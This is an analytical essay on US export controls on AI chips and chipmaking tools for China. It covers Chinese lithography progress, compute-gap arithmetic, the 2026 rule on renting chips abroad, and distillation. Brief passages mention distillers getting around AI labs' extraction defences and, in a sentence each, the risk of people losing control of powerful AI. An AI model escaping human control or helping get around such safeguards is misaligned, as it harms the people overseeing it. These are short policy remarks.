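This shows that controls did not create the ambition, but Triolo's claim is about how fast the industry develops. The early programmes achieved little in lithography. The state-backed firm SMEE had a prototype machine in 2011 that almost nobody bought, and in 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a Chinese lithography machine. For Chinese makers of other tools, such as those for etching, the controls brought in customers that two decades of policy had failed to attract.

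Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 is better evidence for the reply. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Chinese customs officers received orders to block the chip in January 2026, the same month Washington opened the way for sales. By April, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Allowing sales can't keep China dependent on American chips if its government blocks them.

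Jordamøn blames Washington for this, arguing that its repeated policy changes showed Beijing that it couldn't count on American chips. Even if that is right, loosening the controls now would not restore much of China's dependence on them. Chinese state media take the same view. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) cites industry observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its rules. The first controls may therefore have reduced American leverage a good deal, and further controls may reduce it less.

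### What a chip industry needs

The other reply is that the United States restricts chipmaking tools and memory as well as chips, so Chinese companies struggle to meet the demand that chip controls create. People involved in China's lithography programme told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

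An AI chip depends on every step in the table below. The time lags come from CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), and the packaging entry draws on Global Times and Triolo.

| Step | What it involves | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Planning the circuits | Best chips are closest to Nvidia's of about five years ago |
| Lithography | Printing circuit patterns on silicon with light | Advanced fabs rely on imported ASML machines |
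| Fabrication | Turning the patterns into working circuits | Three to five years behind TSMC |
| Memory | Making and stacking fast memory | Three to four years behind, with many defects in HBM |
| Packaging | Joining processors and memory | Main techniques available; CXMT's HBM packaging plant due in late 2026 |
| Software | Making the chips usable for developers | Much less mature than Nvidia's |

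Progress at one step doesn't make up for failure at another. CXMT's ordinary memory is selling well, but only 20–30% of its newest HBM works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Software may be improving faster. Hindustan Times reports, citing people familiar with the work, that DeepSeek is training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek previously failed to train R2 on them, so success would be a large improvement.

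### Why older lithography costs more

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. The deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines in China's advanced fabs use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these, immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML, their only supplier, has never sold one to a customer in China.

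An immersion machine can print the features of a 28-nanometre chip in one exposure. To make a 7-nanometre chip, the fab has to build up some layers from several exposures, as TrendForce (2026) explains. (These numbers are names for generations of technology.) Each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last, and the extra processing creates more chances for defects. Suppose a chip has ten demanding layers and each exposure ruins 1% of the chips. The share that survives is

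- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% with one exposure per layer
- 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% with four exposures per layer

The machine also has to process each of those layers four times, so the fab needs more machines for the same output. BIN.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports ASML's chief executive as saying that some memory makers are replacing repeated DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure because that is cheaper.

Large AI chips are especially prone to defects. For *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor and found that SMIC had made it with its newest DUV process. TechInsights expects the same process to produce too few working large AI chips. According to Triolo, a wafer has room for about 60 of Huawei's AI processors, but reportedly fewer than ten (at most 15%) work.

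He also cites a much higher estimate of 30 working processors per wafer. At that rate, 100,000 wafers would give 3 million processors, compared with 900,000 at nine per wafer. SMIC probably has enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, though it needs many of those wafers for phone chips. It could therefore make far more working AI processors with its existing machines if fewer processors had defects.

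### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026 the state-owned company Aishengna began producing immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's, and BIN.ua says some critical parts come from Japan. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need nine years to make that many.

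China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters describes a prototype in Shenzhen, built by former ASML engineers, that fills almost a whole factory floor. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

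The light source is only one of China's problems in building EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a 15-watt Chinese prototype. Early versions of ASML's production machines had 125–150 watt sources, still far too weak for high-volume manufacturing. China also lacks mirrors as precise as those from ASML's German supplier, Zeiss.

UBS's forecasts in the next table come from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

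| Who gives the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Chinese immersion DUV machines in high-volume production | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese DUV machines making 7-nanometre chips on a large scale | 2032–2038 |
| Triolo, best case | First limited output of chips from Chinese EUV machines | 2027 |
| Chinese government's goal | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
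| UBS | Chinese EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese EUV machines making 5-nanometre chips on a large scale | 2037–2044 |

Much of the disagreement is about whether success means a prototype EUV machine or commercial chips made with EUV. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but customers did not sell chips made with its machines until 2019. The AI Futures Project, which uses this history as its guide, judges China's 2025 prototype to be about as advanced as ASML's test machines of 2006 to 2008. Fabs began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV 12 to 14 years after those machines, which for China would mean 2037 to 2039. The project gets its later dates by adding 23 years, the time the global industry took, to the date China's own effort began.

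A forecast based on one company's history could easily be off by several years. China knows which methods worked, has hired people who used them, and can use AI to help with software and simulation. But its suppliers are weaker, and its fabs have less experience than TSMC, which worked closely with ASML. Test chips around 2030 seem plausible, but large-scale EUV production before then would need much faster progress than any public evidence shows. Triolo says his best case depends on unverified reports.

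### Chip controls take months to work, and tool controls take years

Chip controls affect AI labs quickly because the labs are always waiting for more chips. Two days after the US announced its November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. A government can also reverse the effect quickly by approving sales, as long as the other country allows the imports.

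Controls on chipmaking tools limit what a country's fabs can make years later. The Netherlands blocked an EUV sale to China in 2019 under American pressure. SMIC could still make 7-nanometre chips with its DUV machines, so the effect of the block became clear only gradually, as TSMC moved on to 2 nanometres. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes SMIC's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines stockpiled before the restrictions. The rules also had gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese firms were buying advanced DUV machines that the rules barred only for certain named companies.

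A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, could make tool controls work faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would stop ASML from servicing the immersion machines that SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other companies already own. Machines that break down would be much harder to repair.

Chip controls increase demand for Chinese chips, but controls on chipmaking tools limit how many China can make. Huawei already can't meet demand, so banning more chip imports does little to raise its output in the short term. But it lets Huawei and its suppliers earn more, which pays for new capacity later. Chip controls would therefore be most likely to backfire if the United States and its allies refused to sell China chips but sold it all the tools to make its own.

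Tool controls have their own drawback, because they give Chinese toolmakers a protected market. Triolo argues that relaxing the controls is the only way Washington can slow those companies down. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told The Cipher Brief that strengthening them is the most important step in preventing China from building an AI chip industry that could outcompete America's. Both could be right, because the controls can help China's toolmakers and hurt its chipmakers until Chinese lithography machines are good enough.

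### What would show who is right

The most useful sign will be how Chinese fabs use Chinese lithography machines. The AI Futures Project advises watching this more closely than announcements of breakthroughs. If SMIC uses them for the most demanding layers of 7-nanometre chips by about 2030, and gets as many working chips per wafer as it does with ASML's machines, the critics will have a strong case. If it still depends on its old ASML machines, the tool controls will have held back China's chipmakers despite the extra demand.

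Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, now under 4%, is a better measure of China's progress than Huawei's share of the Chinese market. A steep rise would support critics who say the controls speed up China's chip industry. If Huawei came to dominate its home market without such a rise, China would have replaced imports without catching up.

Neither measure shows what would have happened without controls. Washington could come closest to testing this by letting American toolmakers sell freely to CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory makers. If those companies went back to American tools, the United States would have lost less leverage than Triolo fears. If they kept buying from Naura and AMEC because their tools were good enough, he would be right that the loss is permanent, at least for the tools China has learned to make.

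## How long do chip controls stay useful?

Chip controls can probably keep a wide gap between American and Chinese computing power until at least 2030. They typically delay China from reaching any given AI capability by only months, because better methods keep reducing the compute required. They also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, and that effect should last about as long as the compute gap.

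People who disagree about how long the controls will work often have different effects in mind, so it helps to calculate each effect separately. The worked cases below use illustrative gaps and growth rates, most of which are close to estimates for 2026.

### Keeping a compute gap

Suppose one country has R times as much compute as another, and both grow by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

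lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, so a 25-fold gap is a reasonable example.

| Growth of both sides per year | Lag with a 25-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7.9 years |
| 2.5× | 3.5 years |
| 5× | 2.0 years |

For a given gap in compute, faster growth shortens the lag between leader and follower. If compute grows fivefold a year, a follower with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute is only two years behind. A short lag is therefore not a sign that the controls are failing.

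scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lag: how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only while both sides grow equally fast. If the leader passed the follower's current level 3.5 years ago, and the leader grows 2.5-fold a year while the follower grows 1.5-fold, the follower will need 7.9 years to reach the leader's current level.

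These lags are far longer than the seven-month average Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models, partly because the formula includes only chips. If methods also improve by a factor of e each year and both sides benefit equally, the lag in capability is ln R ÷ ln(g × e). With e = 3, the 3.5-year lag falls to 1.6 years.

The Institute for Progress made a similar calculation, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes. It estimated that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, it put the resulting lead at 13 months. That implies a combined improvement of about 13-fold a year, for instance from 4.3-fold growth in compute and threefold gains in efficiency. The institute then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months,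 which leaves a lag close to the measured one. The evidence on distillation is thin, so this explanation of the gap is plausible but imprecise. ChinaTalk would also add about two months to the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models private for a while and Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

The gap itself can also change. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of f each year, and f is larger than g, the two sides are equal after

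years to parity = ln R ÷ ln(f ÷ g)

With a 25-fold gap, f = 4 and g = 2.5, reaching parity takes about seven years. This time depends heavily on the difference between the growth rates. Parity would take 24 years if the leader grew 3.5-fold a year, but just over three years if it grew 1.5-fold.

No one projects that Huawei's output will grow anywhere near fourfold a year. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, it rises 14- to 20-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about twofold a year. New computing capacity worldwide has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so at that pace the gap would widen. If AI spending levelled off and Nvidia's output grew only as fast as chips' price-performance (1.49-fold a year), Huawei would catch up in about 11 years if it doubled its output every year.

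This formula's weakest assumption is that growth rates stay steady. A small industry can multiply its output for a few years and then run short of chipmaking tools. Imports, rentals and smuggling can also change the gap within months, and Beijing could release the H200s held in Hong Kong at any time.

### Delaying a particular capability

A government may care less about the gap than about when a rival gets a model that can do a specific thing, such as break into well-defended computer systems. Suppose that the capability takes C FLOP with today's methods and that the rival's largest training run so far took c. If its largest run grows by a factor of f each year, and efficiency improves by a factor of e, the rival gets there after

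years to the capability = ln(C ÷ c) ÷ ln(f × e)

For example, a lab whose largest run is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) might want a capability that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the estimate for Grok 4). With e = 3, the lab gets there in 1.6 years if its runs grow threefold a year, and in 2.3 years if chip controls hold that growth to 1.5-fold. The controls therefore delay the lab by about nine months.

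| Efficiency gain per year | Wait if runs grow 3× a year | Wait if runs grow 1.5× a year | Delay from the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.0 years | 3.2 years | 15 months |
| 3× | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 9 months |
| 5× | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 3 months |

A tenfold gain is high for better methods alone, but a follower can also reduce the compute it needs by distilling the leader's models, so the lower rows are not far-fetched. At threefold gains, even a lab whose training runs never grew would reach this capability in 3.2 years.

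The formula also depends on knowing how much compute a capability needs, and Grok 4 probably took more than its performance required. If GPT-5's 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a better guide, the wait is eight months at threefold growth and 12 at 1.5-fold, so the controls add less than four months. The calculation leaves out theft, which would give a lab a finished model without the wait.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026, has become the usual test case. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the think tank IAPS that China would have an equivalent model by February 2027, about ten months after the original. A co-founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) expected one before the end of 2026. Both predictions came before the United States restricted remote access to chips in November. If a Chinese lab still matches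 Mythos by those dates, losing rented chips can't have mattered much for this capability.

### Limiting how widely a model can be used

A finished model still needs chips to run, and the number of chips sets a ceiling on how much work it can do:

copies running at once = chips used for inference × copies per chip

Suppose two labs have identical models, and a chip as fast as an H100 can run ten copies of an AI agent. A lab with 1 million such chips for inference can run 10 million agents, while a lab with 40,000 can run 400,000. This 25-fold gap would be the same whether the smaller lab built its model itself, distilled it or stole it.

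Chip controls may work best at limiting a country's whole AI industry. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they affect an industry more easily than a single training run. A country can gather its best chips to train one important model, but those chips can't also run experiments and serve hundreds of millions of people at the same time.

In July 2025, Moonshot's new Kimi K2 model did very well on tests but ran so slowly that the company publicly acknowledged the complaints. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* adds that DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Publishing the weights helped somewhat, because companies in other countries could then run the models on their own chips. This helps a lab reach foreign users but does little for Chinese organisations that need to keep their data in China.

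Having fewer chips for inference can also slow the development of the next model. Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that reasoning models produce synthetic data that developers use to train stronger models, which then produce better data. A lab that can't run its models at scale benefits less from this loop.

But the ceiling matters less than a 25-fold gap suggests. Each chip can run more copies of a model as models become more efficient, and Huawei's chips lag less in inference than in training. Many useful applications also need little compute. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese education technology company says the November restrictions have barely affected firms that build AI into their products, since few of them train models.

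### Published estimates

In November 2026 ChinaTalk published a model of how much the rule on remote access would delay Chinese companies. It measures months of compute delay, meaning how much later they would reach a given amount of compute with the rule than without it. The model counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad, because smaller clusters are of little use for training a leading model.

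In the main result, every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops will delay China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay China by between five and six months, and stopping all of it by a little under a year.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Rented chips make up about a third of the compute that Chinese labs can use for frontier training. If the labs lost them, the remaining stock would have to grow 1.5-fold to make up the loss, which would take about ten months at 1.6-fold growth a year. Recovery would be quicker if China's stock grows faster, unless rented chips would have made up a larger share by 2028.

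ChinaTalk's figure is for the delay in compute. The delay in capability is probably shorter because Chinese labs can learn from models that American labs have already released. About half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty over how much rented compute the rule will affect, which depends on what the rule covers, how many licences officials grant and how many companies evade it.

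CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But it argued that the outcome depends on whether China can bring together enough chips for at least one lab to match the leaders, not on national totals. CSIS thought China could do this in the near term by combining smuggled chips, weaker chips made for the Chinese market and domestic ones, but that this mix would no longer be enough once a training run needs millions of chips.

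CSIS expected a single training run to need millions of chips by 2030. On the fivefold trend, a 100-day run in January 2028 would already need 8.1 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress expected China to have 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented ones that it may now lose. Extending the run to nearly nine months and using 8-bit numbers would cut the need to about 1.5 million, so China might not run short until 2029, when the same approach would take nearly 8 million. It may run short sooner in practice, because Horinger, one of its largest known campuses, has only 81,000 H100-equivalents, and the public evidence doesn't show China pooling chips on the scale that CSIS expected. CSIS also warned that China could hide such a project, perhaps for a year or two.

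Epoch AI instead compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. Based on the companies' published plans, it expects Huawei's to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei aims to quadruple its chips' performance by 2028, but the manufacturing process it will probably use by then fits only 20% more transistors into the same area. Nvidia could fit nearly four times as many transistors as Huawei into a given area in 2028 by combining stacked chips with finer transistors.

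A four-year lag in chips means that a Chinese lab without Nvidia chips will pay more for the same compute until the end of the decade. Its models won't necessarily lag by four years, since the lab can use more chips or better methods. The four-year estimate relies on company plans, and Huawei has already moved one of its planned chips to an earlier date.

### The first effects of the rule on renting

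The rule is only a few weeks old and the licence deadline for existing data centres has not yet passed, so most of the evidence to date consists of expectations.

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the model has about 3 trillion parameters and was already behind schedule, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but it can't explain much of the earlier delay. In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is based on an older model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

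Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent chips abroad, and it expects longer gaps between major releases if it loses them. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 might not arrive until the middle of 2027. That would be a year after K3, but K3 also came a year after K2, with K2.5 in between, so the date alone is weak evidence of a delay. Moonshot's other decisions are stronger evidence of its exposure. It has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

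Tencent also expects delays to its next models. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule leaves every Chinese company with less advanced compute, no matter when it started renting or building abroad. Alibaba's chief executive said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, though it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

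Large companies have some protection. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips and will be first in line for the best Chinese ones. Smaller labs such as Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek make no profit and need a steady run of new models to raise money, so a six-month delay could threaten their survival.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, expects the two American measures to work at different times. Blocking distillation affects post-training, so it slows the updates labs release between flagship models. Losing rented chips affects the large pre-training runs for the flagships. If he is right, most of the rule's effect will appear later in 2027.

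Suppliers reacted to the rule faster than labs did. The day after it took effect, a data centre company that serves Alibaba abandoned a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia and lost its deposit, according to Mint. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have paused shipments of some chips to ByteDance and Baidu, because the rule also requires factories to check their customers more carefully. Some data centres in Southeast Asia may now cut prices to attract American customers. Any chips those customers rent will widen the compute gap, because American companies will gain computing power and Chinese companies will lose it.

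### What would shorten the useful period

**Weak enforcement** is the most immediate danger. ChinaTalk estimates that a rule would gain about three months if it stopped 30% of rented compute, and eight or nine months if it stopped 80%. The exemption for recommendation systems could account for much of that difference. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Malaysia's Johor state, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, and officials will have to decide how much of that customer's computing counts as recommending videos. A court could also weaken the rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's authority to issue it is open to dispute.

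The bureau has had few people to check where chips go. Mint reports that the bureau had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, with one for all of Southeast Asia. It should have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. In one pending case, prosecutors allege that a company sent $510 million of servers to China and showed an inspector dummy machines with stickers from the real ones. Some people in the industry expect small suppliers that lose their Chinese tenants to smuggle the chips into China. That would be worse for the United States than the rentals were, because a new rule could no longer cut off access to those chips.

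**Faster gains in efficiency** would shorten the delay in reaching any given capability, as the table above shows. They would have much less effect on the compute gap, and a lab with 25 times as many chips could still run 25 times as many copies of a more efficient model.

**A Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking machines** would take years to close the gap in computing power. Suppose China had good lithography machines of its own in 2030, and its compute then grew fourfold a year while the leader's grew 2.5-fold. A 25-fold gap would shrink to about 10-fold after two years and 4-fold after four, and would close in about 2037. The controls would lose value long before then as the gap narrowed.

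If growth slowed among the leaders while China kept building, chip controls would stay useful for less time. But slower growth would also give Chinese labs less to copy, so its overall effect is harder to judge.

### What would lengthen it

If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, any fixed stock of chips soon becomes too small. That is why CSIS expects China's patchwork of chips to fail eventually, and why a few months' delay in getting new chips can be a serious setback.

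Growing demand for inference would also keep the controls useful for longer. An agent that works for hours needs far more compute than a chatbot that answers a short question, and a company may want to run thousands of agents. Reinforcement learning adds to the demand because the model has to generate many attempts. If progress depends more on running models, a Chinese lab can gain less by concentrating its chips on one pre-training run.

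### Why an American slowdown cuts both ways

Suppose China's compute doubles every year and the leader starts with 25 times as much. The gap keeps widening if the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but it closes in about 11 years if the leader slows to 1.5-fold. The usual objection to slowing down is that it would let China catch up in this way.

A single cut in compute would shorten American labs' lead by relatively little, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead before accounting for distillation. On that estimate, if American labs gave up half of their compute, their advantage would fall to 8-fold and their lead to just under ten months.

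Chinese labs would probably slow down as well. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. They distil American models, copy methods that American labs have proved, and buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months later. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If American labs held back each new model for another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait just as long to learn from it, so the true gap might not shrink at all.

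This argument gets weaker if American labs succeed in blocking distillation. Anthropic says its newest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If they keep working, Chinese labs will depend less on American progress, and an American slowdown will slow them less. A lab that wants to be able to slow down safely would then have to rely more on the chip gap. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the new defences, and the code and actions that an AI agent produces for a paying customer are hard to hide.

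### If transformative AI comes soon

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Some forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Anthropic expects it by 2028. The AI Futures Project forecast that the most important period would be 2027 and 2028, when AI systems would rapidly improve their successors and China's chipmakers would still be catching up.

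On this view, controls only have to hold for two or three years, while Huawei is still short of memory and has no access to the best lithography, rather than until 2040. A lead of a few months could also be worth more than it is now. If AI makes research five times as fast, six months of research would produce as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a similar conclusion from the present lead of six to nine months, saying that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

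Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that extra time helps only if people use it well. He objected to earlier proposals for a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks if labs used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that labs in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he combines these steps with strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

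Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. That lead is about seven months by most measurements, or perhaps nine after allowing for unreleased models. ChinaTalk estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could no longer follow American ones so closely. Slowing down by a year would use up almost all of that longer lead, and two years would exceed it. Controls can provide part of the time Amodei wants, but the rest would have to come from an agreement with China.

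Qian doubts that the United States would slow down even if it had a large lead. She asked people in Washington who wanted tighter controls how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. China has been months behind on every serious measure, yet each new Chinese success, from open models to electricity supply, becomes another reason to put off slowing down. If no lead is ever large enough, American labs will use the time gained from controls to go faster.

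Many safety measures would take far less time than a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the specific rules safety advocates ask for would reduce American labs' tenfold advantage in compute by perhaps 1–2%. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, losing 2% of it sets a lab back by about eight days. The present lead is easily large enough to absorb that delay, so concern that the lead is too small is a poor reason to reject such rules.

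In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the value of a US lead in AI. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks how China would react if it saw such dominance coming. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh everything else, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. These questions weaken the claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive, but they don't show that a lead is worthless. An advantage in chips would also help with several of the things on his list, since factories and armed forces will need chips to run AI.

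### The case that chips matter less than supposed

A broader sceptical argument is that chip policy is badly timed whether transformative AI comes soon or late. If it comes in the next year or two, it is too late for most policies to change who has the chips, because a new chip factory takes years to build. If it comes after 2035, China will have had time to build its own industry, and the countries that use AI most widely will gain the most. In either case, on this view, a ban only raises the price of chips, because they are worth so much to Chinese companies that they will still find a way to buy or rent them.

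The first half of this argument is much stronger against subsidies for new factories than against export controls, because controls on chips and rentals work within months. The argument also leaves out the years in between. If transformative AI comes between 2028 and 2035, controls will have had time to build up a large gap, and China may not have had time to close it.

Chip controls can keep the gap in computing power wide even if some shipments get through. Smugglers and middlemen can supply hundreds of thousands of chips, but American companies buy millions. The controls act like a tax, and a high enough tax changes behaviour. Chips are also harder to replace than most goods, because so few companies can make the best ones.

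Using AI widely doesn't remove the need for chips. A country can spread small models through its economy with modest hardware, but if the most valuable uses involve millions of capable agents, its supply of chips will limit how many agents it can run. The sceptics' point about adoption is best read as a warning that a country can have the chips and still waste them.

The argument that chip controls push China towards self-sufficiency is most persuasive for the late 2030s. By then, controls that began in 2022 would have had well over a decade to have this effect, and Chinese factories may be able to make good chips in large numbers. Controls also have a drawback that none of the formulas include. If the greatest danger is losing control of AI, the United States and China will need to cooperate, and years of conflict over chips could make that harder.
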